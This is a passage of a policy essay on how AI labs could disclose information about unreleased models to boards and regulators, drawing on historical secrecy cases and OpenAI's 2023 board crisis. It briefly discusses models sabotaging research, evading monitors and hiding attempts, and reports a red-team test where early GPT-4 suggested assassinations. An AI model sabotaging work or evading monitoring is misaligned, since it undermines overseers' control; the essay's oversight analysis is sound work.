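Several of the risks in the table have nothing to do with security. Evidence of weak safeguards or missing whistleblower protections would embarrass a lab, but embarrassment doesn't help a thief, so it shouldn't count towards a security claim. A better argument for keeping some of this evidence confidential is that a lab forced to publish every unflattering finding may stop looking for problems. Confidential review by a regulator or evaluator avoids this without letting the lab keep the findings to itself.

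Labs may not agree to disclose everything, so Charnock and colleagues pick out four items that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

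The choice is sensible, but the items on monitoring and mitigations concern safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues themselves consider risky to describe in detail. Their claim of "little cost" holds only if labs answer those items in general terms or in confidence. The share of changes that experts review is probably the best of the four to disclose, because an overseer can learn a good deal about the risk of unnoticed sabotage from a single percentage, while a competitor gets almost nothing to copy.

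### Four questions about each fact

Categories are too broad to determine which facts must stay secret. For example, a benchmark score and a figure for computing power both count as "capabilities" but differ greatly in sensitivity. A lab or an overseer can sort facts more precisely by asking four questions about each one.

1. **Who could misuse it, and how?** The answer should name a kind of person and an action, such as a competitor copying a technique or an employee evading a monitor. The culprit could also be the model itself, if it is misaligned and learns how the lab watches it.
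2. **Does it reveal a method or only a result?** A method lets the reader do something new. A result usually just tells the reader that the lab has done it.
3. **How fast does its sensitivity fade?** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. Outsiders may also be able to work out a fact for themselves, in which case hiding it achieves little.
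4. **Which overseer needs it?** The board, a regulator, an evaluator and the public make different decisions, and few of those decisions require a description of how a model was made.

A lab should publish a fact if nobody can name a plausible way to misuse it. It can usually publish a sensitive result later or in a less precise form. It should keep a method secret unless an overseer needs it to do its job, and then share it only with that overseer, in confidence. The table applies these rules to six facts.

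| Fact | Possible misuse | Method or result | How fast it fades | Who needs it | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public AI research benchmark | Competitors gauge the lab's lead | Result | Within months | All overseers | The public |
| Date when staff began using an unreleased model | Competitors and thieves learn that the model exists | Result | When the lab announces the model | Board and government first, then the public | Regulator at once; public on announcement |
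| Share of computing power given to internal models | Competitors infer strategy and may speed up | Result | Within months | Board and regulator | Exact figure to the regulator; a rough one to the public |
| Training recipe | Well-equipped competitors build better models | Method | Possibly not for years | Normally nobody outside | Stays inside the lab |
| Details of a monitoring system | Insiders, thieves or the model evade it | Method | When the lab replaces the system | Regulator and evaluator | Details in confidence; overall test results to the public |
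| Attempts by a model to sabotage research | An account of how the lab caught the model helps the next attempt | A result, with a method in the details | The count quickly, the details slowly | All overseers | Count to the public; details to the regulator |

Chan and colleagues' sensitivity ratings for their own measures mostly agree with this sorting. They rate benchmark scores as low in sensitivity and the distribution of computing power as high. They rate sabotage incidents as moderate to high, but partly because news of them could undermine confidence in a company's products. Without that reason, the case for hiding the number of incidents is weak. The number needs careful reading, though, because it can rise when monitoring improves and will be too low if models hide their attempts.

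The share of computing power that goes to internal models is the hardest of the six to publish safely. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures. A lab could set January's share at 100 and report later months relative to it, so a rise from 20% to 30% would appear as a rise from 100 to 150. This hides the share itself but still shows a sudden shift that might alarm competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide figures. Combining the figures protects individual labs only if enough labs report. If only two do, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. While few companies are at the frontier, a lab should probably publish no more than a broad range, such as "between a quarter and a half".

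An overseer may need to know a particular fact about a training recipe, such as whether an unreleased model wrote some of the training data. The lab can answer that while keeping the rest of the recipe secret. Many sensitive documents can be split this way, because they contain both a method that should stay secret and results that an overseer needs.

Information about monitoring systems can also be split this way. The overall share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitor catches is much less sensitive than a list of the attempts it missed, which would show how to evade it. If published, the list could also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn from it.

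### Where the sorting fails

The second question's assumption that a result is safer to reveal than a method is sometimes wrong, because the result can be the valuable part. Aschenbrenner tells how, in 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. German researchers had no correct figure to compare it with, and pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake ultimately doomed the German project. Even if it mattered less, publishing Fermi's figure could have corrected it.

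Facts about AI capabilities can work the same way. If a lab announces that its unreleased model has learned to do something new, competitors learn that it is possible and may guess how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI showed its first such model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own four months later, although DeepSeek may already have been working on it before OpenAI's announcement.

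In these cases, it also helps to ask whether a well-informed competitor would change its plans on learning the fact. Fermi's number would probably have changed the German project's plans, because it contradicted what its researchers believed. News that a larger model scores higher on coding tests would change very little, since every frontier developer already expects it. News that an unfamiliar way of training works much better could redirect a competitor's whole research programme. In that case, the lab should describe what the model can do and leave out anything that points to the cause.

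If the ability is dangerous, a lab may have to disclose even a revealing fact. AI Frontiers argues that the months between a model's first internal use and its release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms repair software before attackers get similar tools. The buffer is useless if nobody outside the lab knows about the danger. The lab can limit the exposure by telling the government and the affected software makers first, and the public once the urgent repairs are done.

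Harmless facts can also become sensitive in combination, so sorting them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a lab publishes a model's benchmark scores, and a competitor estimates the computing power used to train it from data-centre records. If the model matches an older one that needed three times as much, the competitor learns that the lab's methods have improved about threefold. It then knows there is something worth stealing, even though it doesn't know what the methods are. Someone at the lab therefore has to check each new disclosure against everything already public, including outsiders' estimates.

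What must stay secret also changes over time. As models take over more research, logs that once recorded routine coding may contain a lab's best ideas, and a technique that was secret last year may now be in textbooks. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. A lab could review what it keeps secret on the same schedule and release whatever no longer needs protection.

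## Testing a claim that security requires secrecy

Sorting facts by sensitivity works only if whoever sorts them is careful and honest. An overseer usually sees only a lab's statement that some fact must stay hidden, and cannot check that statement without seeing the fact. Governments have made such claims for much longer than AI labs have. Many of the documents they withheld have since become public, so outsiders can now compare what officials said about a secret with the secret itself.

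### United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a US Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people aboard died, including three of the four civilian observers. The three observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew members' statements to investigators.

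The Air Force refused to hand over the report. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The service's chief lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, and offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified. The trial judge asked to read the report to decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, the judge treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded damages. An appeals court upheld the decision.

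The Supreme Court reversed the decision and accepted that the government may withhold military secrets from a court, a right now called the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must claim the privilege formally, after personally considering the matter, and the judge must decide whether the circumstances justify it. If they show a "reasonable danger" that producing the document would expose military matters, the judge should accept the claim without reading the document, even in private. If a litigant has a strong need for the document, the judge should examine the claim more closely, but no need overrides the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

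The justices had not read the report either. They inferred that it probably mentioned the equipment because the purpose of the flight was to test it. They also observed that nothing linked the equipment to the accident, and concluded that the widows could make their case by questioning the crew. That observation could also have supported ordering disclosure, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the Air Force could have deleted the references to it and handed over the rest. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, whose book on the case the Federation of American Scientists summarises, argues that the Court could have let the award stand or sent the report to a judge for private review. The widows later settled for 75% of the original award.

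Early in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the dead engineers, learned online that the government had declassified old accident records, and she ordered the ones on this crash. The investigators had blamed the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling*. The committee's *Original state secrets case papers* adds that the records referred to "secret electronic gear" but gave no details of it.

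The families then asked the courts to set the settlement aside, arguing that the Air Force had lied. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To reopen a case that had gone to the Supreme Court and back, the families had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an officer of the court had committed intentional fraud. Much of the argument was about the word "its" in the Secretary's objection to releasing information about "its operation or performance". The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment's, but the judges thought it more natural to read it as the plane's. The report did discuss how the B-29 worked, so on that reading the Secretary's claim was true.

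The judges also listed details that might have interested a Soviet spy in 1948, such as the name of the squadron and the need for a plane that could fly at 20,000 feet. They fairly warned that nobody can be sure, fifty years later, which details would have mattered, and the families never proved that anyone lied. But the ruling did not establish that the whole report needed protection. The details the judges listed would fill a few lines, and much of the rest of the report was evidence against the organisation claiming the privilege.

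### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* published parts of a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, had leaked it. The government sued both newspapers to stop further publication, but this time its opponents already had the documents.

In *The Cynicism of Secrecy*, Bagdikian describes a closed hearing at which a Justice Department lawyer produced a sheaf of pages and told the judge that publishing them would leave the country dangerously exposed to Soviet attack. The *Post* had brought its Pentagon correspondent, George Wilson, who recognised the material and showed that a Senate committee had already published it. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers fifteen days after the first suit began. In *Reynolds*, only the Air Force had the report, so outsiders could not check the secrecy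 claim against it for almost half a century.

Erwin Griswold, the solicitor general, had argued the government's case before the Supreme Court. In a 1989 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. He also said there was "massive" overclassification, which means marking information secret when its release would do no real harm, or classifying it at a higher level than it needs. *How Much Overclassification?* (2005) lists his judgement first among its expert estimates. Griswold thought officials overclassified mainly to avoid embarrassment.

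His admission carries weight because he had once argued the opposite when much was at stake. But it covers only what the newspapers had. Ellsberg had withheld four volumes on peace negotiations for fear of damaging the talks, so publication was harmless partly because of what he left out.

### How much secrecy is unnecessary

One bad claim in a famous case could be an exception. Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to find out how common the problem was. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the commission's 1997 report, found a widespread belief inside the government that the classification system protected too much while failing to protect the most important secrets. It also collected estimates of overclassification, and officials gave more estimates at a 2004 congressional hearing.

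| Who made the estimate | Share that did not need to be secret | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, before 1997 | 1–10% of documents | The office's own estimate |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | About 90% | What would no longer qualify under a narrower system they proposed |
| Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of the National Security Council | About 90% | Personal judgement |
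| Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, 2004 | About 50% | Personal judgement, in testimony |
| William Leonard, head of the Information Security Oversight Office, 2004 | More than 50% | Personal judgement, in testimony |
| Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission, 2004 | 75% | The secret files Kean read about the attacks |

The estimates vary widely partly because they measure different things. Kean saw recent intelligence on one subject, and the House staff were measuring the effect of their own proposal. None of the figures comes from a random sample of documents that independent reviewers marked again. The Moynihan Commission doubted that anyone could produce a precise number. Counting has since become harder. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the oversight office last reported a government-wide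 total for 2017, when officials made about 49 million classification decisions, and then stopped because the agencies' data were so poor.

Haave and Leonard's testimony is the most persuasive, because both helped to run the system and had little to gain by criticising it. Leonard's answer is also far higher than the same office's estimate from a few years earlier. An overseer can reasonably conclude that a "secret" stamp, on its own, is weak evidence that release would do harm. Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for AI labs.

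### Why people mark too much

Officials can lose their clearance, job and liberty for leaking a secret, but they normally face no penalty for stamping a harmless memo "secret", and those who do so are often impossible to identify. Ellsberg stood trial under the Espionage Act for leaking. The Moynihan Commission found that 94% of classification actions were "derivative", meaning that someone had copied a marking from an earlier document or applied a guide. About three million people could do this, most with little or no training, and few agencies required them to record their names with the decision.

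Much of this secrecy is habit. The commission found a memo about an agency's family day that was classified because the person who signed it worked under cover, though leaving out the name would have solved the problem. When its staff asked why certain slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, describes an experienced reviewer who censored the same White House email twice, about a week apart, blacking out the middle the first time and the top and bottom the second. Together, the two versions revealed the entire text. The reviewer explained that different stories had been in the news each time.

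Officials sometimes classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment, although US rules forbid this. The Army's 2004 report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib was stamped "Secret", according to the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*. Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of pages on missing servicemen, thought that at most a couple of hundred still mattered to security. According to the Moynihan Commission, he said that the rest were more often secret "to hide negative political information".

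The claim is hardest to test when the information would both help an enemy and embarrass the people keeping it secret. For six years, officials kept secret a study showing that 40% of the Army's chemical warfare masks leaked, according to HeraldNet's *The U.S. has too many secrets*. The finding would have been useful to an enemy with poison gas, so there was a security reason to withhold it. But the soldiers who wore the masks needed to know, and secrecy relieved the Army of pressure to replace the masks.

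The incentives inside an AI lab are similar. An engineer who reveals a training method may be fired and sued, while nobody is likely to be punished for treating a harmless test result as confidential. Most internal information is also confidential by default. US law treats nuclear weapons information the same way, as "born classified", and a government study group quoted by the National Security Archive concluded in 1997 that this approach encourages overclassification.

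### Theranos

Private companies can do the same with trade secrets. Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, advertised more than 200 laboratory tests and said its technology needed only a few drops of blood from a finger. It refused to let outsiders examine its device, saying competitors would copy it. When a *New Yorker* journalist asked Holmes in 2014 how it worked, she said that "a chemistry is performed so that a chemical reaction occurs". The pharmacy chain Walgreens put Theranos testing centres in its shops even though Theranos had refused to let Walgreens' own consultant see the laboratory.

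The device could perform only about a dozen of the tests. Theranos ran the others on commercial machines, some of which it had modified. The secrecy began to fail in 2015, when former employees talked to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou and one of them wrote to federal regulators. Inspectors, who had a legal right to enter the laboratory, found problems serious enough to endanger patients. In 2016 Theranos threw out two years of results from the device, and a jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

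Trade secrecy could justify Theranos hiding how its device worked, but not whether the results were right. Anyone could have checked the results by sending samples from the same patients to Theranos and to a hospital laboratory, without learning anything about the machine's design. An evaluator can likewise measure what an AI model does without learning how the lab trained it. The analogy is limited because Theranos was hiding a product that did not work, whereas an AI lab may be hiding one that works alarmingly well. But a lab can also hide failures, such as a monitoring system that misses most of what it should catch.

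### Checks on government secrecy

In **private review by a judge**, the judge reads the disputed document alone and decides whether the secrecy claim is sound. The Supreme Court declined to require this check in *Reynolds*. Courts have used it cautiously, and tend to defer to officials about particular documents while rejecting the most sweeping claims. Blanton describes a suit over the CIA's daily intelligence briefs for President Johnson, in which the CIA argued that every such brief was an intelligence method. The courts let it withhold the two briefs at issue but refused to exempt all the daily briefs.

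A judge who reads evidence in private also sees only one side's account. Judges of a secret US surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general compared the applications with the FBI's files and found 17 significant errors and omissions.

**Cleared lawyers** have a security clearance that lets them study secret evidence and challenge it, though they may not discuss it with their clients. They represented Huzaifa Parhat, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, in a 2008 appeal. The government relied on intelligence reports that gave no sources for their main claims, and suggested that the claims were reliable because several documents repeated them. The court rejected this argument and overturned the finding that Parhat was an enemy combatant.

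**Inspectors general** are investigators inside a department who have wide access to its files and report to both Congress and the department's head. The Page investigation shows what they can do when they check a specific claim against the records. They may be less critical of their department's general habits. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound", nine years before Haave put the error rate at about half.

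**Briefings to selected legislators** let a few elected representatives learn of secret programmes. The Moynihan Commission reported that, for the most sensitive "waived" programmes, officials orally briefed only the leaders of the relevant committees and sometimes a few others. Legislators are a weak check if they can't take advice on what they hear. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff. Legislators who object also can't easily say so in public. Congressman George Brown gave up a seat on the House intelligence committee to speak freely about the commercial uses of satellites.

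Expiry dates require whoever wants to keep a secret to justify it. A 1995 presidential order made most historical records public after 25 years unless an agency could justify an exemption. Agencies had declassified more than a billion pages by September 2004, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report to the President on Declassification*. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) nevertheless judged the programme a mixed success, and exemptions can last a very long time. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets* reported that papers on secret ink from the First World War were still under review when they were more than ninety years old.

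**An appeals panel** has produced the clearest numbers. If an agency refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main security departments and the National Archives. From 1996 to 2019, the panel overruled the agency at least partly on three-quarters of 3,168 documents, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). It released 998 in full (32%) and 1,367 in part (43%), and upheld the agency on 803 (25%). In fiscal year 2024 it overruled the agency at least partly on 26 of 33 documents, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

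The panel's members are themselves security officials, and they still disagreed with the original agency most of the time, so whether a document stays secret depends a lot on who decides. The three-quarters figure can't be applied to all secrets, because people appeal over documents they have reason to think harmless, and many of those are old.

The panel's weakness is that it is slow. In 2024 it received 34 appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, which cut its backlog of about 1,200 by 24. At that rate, clearing the rest would take about fifty years. More than half of the waiting cases exist because an agency missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). New rules from August 2026 let the panel send those cases back and track whether the agencies answer.

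### Which checks reach a private lab

Little of this applies to an AI lab unless someone sues it or a law creates an equivalent.

| Check | What a lab has by default | What an arrangement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Private review by a judge | Nothing, unless there is a lawsuit | A regulator's right to read any passage the lab withholds |
| Cleared lawyers | Lawyers in a lawsuit who may see documents their clients may not | Vetted experts who argue against the lab's claim |
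| Inspector general | Internal auditors whom management can dismiss | An inspector whom only the board or a regulator can remove |
| Briefings to legislators | Whatever management chooses to tell directors and officials | A right to bring technical advisers and keep notes |
| Expiry dates | None; a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it | A date or event after which the lab must release the fact or justify itself again |
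| Appeals panel | None | An outside panel with deadlines and binding decisions |

In one respect, a lab is in a weaker position than the Air Force was, because it cannot invoke the state secrets privilege itself. In *Reynolds*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege belongs to the government and that a private party can neither claim nor waive it. US courts give trade secrets no absolute protection, and a judge can order a company to produce them under strict limits on who may read them. The government could still claim the privilege to protect facts about a lab's models. It already classifies the threshold that determines which models it may preview before release, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

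The appeals panel would be the most useful check to copy, because most disputes over a report will concern a sentence or figure that one informed reader could settle in an afternoon. The government's panel works because officials from one department judge another's secrets, but a panel drawn from rival labs would reveal each lab's methods to its competitors. Retired researchers and security specialists with no stake in any lab would be safer members, although they too would become targets for spies. The panel would also need to treat a lab's silence as a refusal, so that a lab could not win by failing to reply.

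Even without a panel, having an outsider read the full document can help. METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research speed. Readers of the published version therefore know that someone outside the company has weighed that evidence, which was not true of the accident report in 1953.

### Secrets worth keeping

The same record also includes cases where officials were right to keep secrets. Britain concealed for decades that it had broken Germany's Enigma cipher, and during the war a single disclosure could have led Germany to change its codes. The appeals panel, which leans towards release, still kept secret all or part of 68% of the documents it reviewed up to 2019. When President Trump said in 2026 that one official could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that cyber tools could be ruined and lives lost, as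 DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*.

A foreword to the Moynihan report argues that if the system must lean one way, it should "err on the side of secrecy". The best reason for this view is that a government can release a document later but cannot take it back once it is out. Likewise, a lab could not undo a leak of its training methods to competitors.

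The argument for secrecy is strong against publication but much weaker against showing a document in confidence to one vetted person, which is all the trial judge in *Reynolds* asked for. Withholding can also do irreversible harm, as it could have to a soldier with a leaking mask. Excessive secrecy makes the real secrets harder to guard, because people stop taking secrecy markings seriously. Blanton, a persistent critic of classification, wants "high fences around small graveyards of what could really hurt us".

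### Questions to put to a security claim

An overseer who meets a security claim can test it with these questions, most of which a lab can answer without revealing the secret.

1. **Which words or figures would do the harm?** If the lab can point to them, it can usually remove them and hand over the rest. A claim that covers a whole document, as the Air Force's did, deserves suspicion.
2. **What could an adversary do with the information that they can't do now?** The government's lawyers in 1971 had apparently not checked what was already public.
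3. **Would the information embarrass the lab, or expose it to a lawsuit or regulation?** This does not make the claim false, but it is a reason for someone else to decide.
4. **Who outside the lab has compared the claim with the document?** An affidavit from a senior executive is no substitute, since the courts in *Reynolds* had sworn statements too.
5. **Did that person have expert help, and did anyone argue the other side?** A director who hears a ten-minute oral summary is in much the same position as Senator Rockefeller.
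6. **Who is at risk if the information stays hidden?** If the danger falls on people outside the lab, the lab should at least tell someone who can protect them.
7. **Could the lab prove the point without revealing the secret?** Theranos could have had its results checked without opening its machine, and a lab can often let an evaluator run a test.
8. **Who made the decision, and when will someone review it?** A named person and a date make careless claims less likely. The CIA and the Department of Energy already required written reasons for original classification decisions in the 1990s, and reported no significant burden.

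## Keeping a company's board informed about unreleased models

Labs have the least security justification for withholding information from their own directors, who have a legal duty to protect the company's secrets. Yet directors can know very little about the company's models. The best-documented example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Several people involved have since testified under oath.

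### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its board had six members. Sam Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no examples.

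More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Altman returned after four days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. People still disagree about what Altman had kept from the directors and whether any of it concerned dangerous models.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

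Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave the best-known example in May 2024, when she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In the same interview, reported by Fortune (2024), she said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also rejected her account of Altman, saying they had found him forthcoming in six months of close contact.

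The reply is consistent with Toner's point about Twitter, but it suggests that the directors missed a product launch rather than a jump in capability. The jump came with GPT-4, which OpenAI had in house by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, describes testing an early GPT-4 for two months as an outside volunteer. The version he tested was helpful-only, meaning it would answer almost any request. When Labenz role-played an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some of them. Labenz asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing the model, got no answer, and took the matter to a board member.

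The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had never used it. OpenAI soon removed Labenz from the test for talking to outsiders. When the director looked into the complaint, staff said that Labenz could not be trusted, and the director ended the conversation with him.

This account comes from one person with a grievance and does not name the director, but its details are plausible and describe a common weakness. The director learned about an unreleased model from a demonstration that staff had arranged, and the same staff then judged the credibility of the only outsider who had offered a different view.

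### Disputed safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that reviewed new models and features before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's account, which draws on insiders. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to Hagey, a director heard about the test from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

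A similar dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave evidence about it in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

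Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence on this point, because she spoke under oath about a conversation she took part in. Sutskever's is much weaker. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he admitted that his knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo episode came from Murati, that he had not asked the lawyer concerned, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

The only public accounts of the 2022 approvals come from Toner and from insiders. The committee's own records could presumably settle the matter quickly, and a director who routinely received them would not have needed to rely on Altman's word.

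### The Q* letter

Shortly after Altman's return, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before his dismissal, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and relied on two unnamed people, who called it a key development before the dismissal. The report linked the letter to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project that could solve some mathematical problems.

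*The Verge* then reported, also citing an unnamed source, that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the researchers' concerns had not caused the board's action. Toner has since denied that a technical advance frightened the directors.

The evidence that Q* caused the dismissal is therefore poor, and the person best placed to confirm the story denies it. But the research was real, and Reuters later reported that it continued under the name Strawberry, the project that led to OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the week of the dismissal, Altman told an audience at an international summit that he had witnessed a recent breakthrough. So OpenAI probably had an important advance in progress, but outsiders still can't establish what its directors had heard about it.

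### The investigation and the trial

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. It also found that concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, or the company's finances had not prompted the decision to remove Altman. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and noted that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

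Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the previous directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. When Toner repeated her criticisms, Taylor said the company was "disappointed" and pointed to the independent review, Silicon UK reported.

The finding about product safety concerns only the directors' motive. A board can dismiss a chief executive for being unreliable, even about safety reviews, without believing that any product is dangerous. WilmerHale's summary therefore doesn't show that Altman had told the board everything it needed to know about safety. After the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

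Musk's suit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, came to trial in spring 2026, and much of the evidence concerned Altman's dismissal. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but said he had later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

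The jury rejected Musk's suit, and Musk said he would appeal (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled OpenAI's directors, because the jurors had to decide only whether OpenAI had wronged Musk.

Sutskever's deposition explains why the old board was so badly prepared. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors then asked him for a memo, and he wrote 52 pages, based largely on screenshots from Murati. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he feared that it would leak and that Altman would then "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". The memo suggested people the board could talk to, but Sutskever knew of no effort to contact them. He called the process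 rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

### What directors may demand

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a corporation's board directs its business. Section 220 of the state's corporation law also lets each director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, even if every other director objects. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, which handles business disputes, to order access. The company then has to prove that the purpose is improper.

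So a lab can't normally refuse a director a safety evaluation by calling it a trade secret. Classified government work is an exception, because directors need a security clearance to see it. The director's right covers records, so a director who wants to try an unreleased model may need the rest of the board to order it. A director also has to know or suspect that a record exists before asking for it.

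Directors also have a duty to stay informed. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to its attention. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, while the board heard mostly good news. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the board apparently had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. A frontier developer's most important risk arguably comes from what its models can do, including unreleased ones.

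In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that the duty extends to senior officers, who must watch for warning signs in their own areas and report them upwards.

These duties are hard to enforce. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness, and courts can usually act only after the damage is done. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This is reasonable because directors cannot check everything, but it means a director who believes a reassuring summary runs little legal risk.

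A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue for it, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said a nonprofit board must choose and evaluate the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra.

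### How a board can miss a jump in capability

Directors can miss something important even when the chief executive is honest. Labenz found that OpenAI's own staff knew GPT-4 was stronger than earlier models, but those had not caught on, and the staff did not know whether GPT-4 would. A chief executive who sincerely repeated that view to the board would have understated the model. Someone has to test a new model thoroughly before anyone can report accurately on it, and the most useful report may come from the person who tested it.

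Information also gets less precise on its way up to the board. "It is much better at coding" could describe a modest improvement or a model that can do a day's work alone, and a director would need the test results to know which. A demonstration is vivid but shows only what the presenter chose. The GPT-4 that Labenz tested looked impressive in ordinary use, but it would also suggest murders, which became clear only when someone asked.

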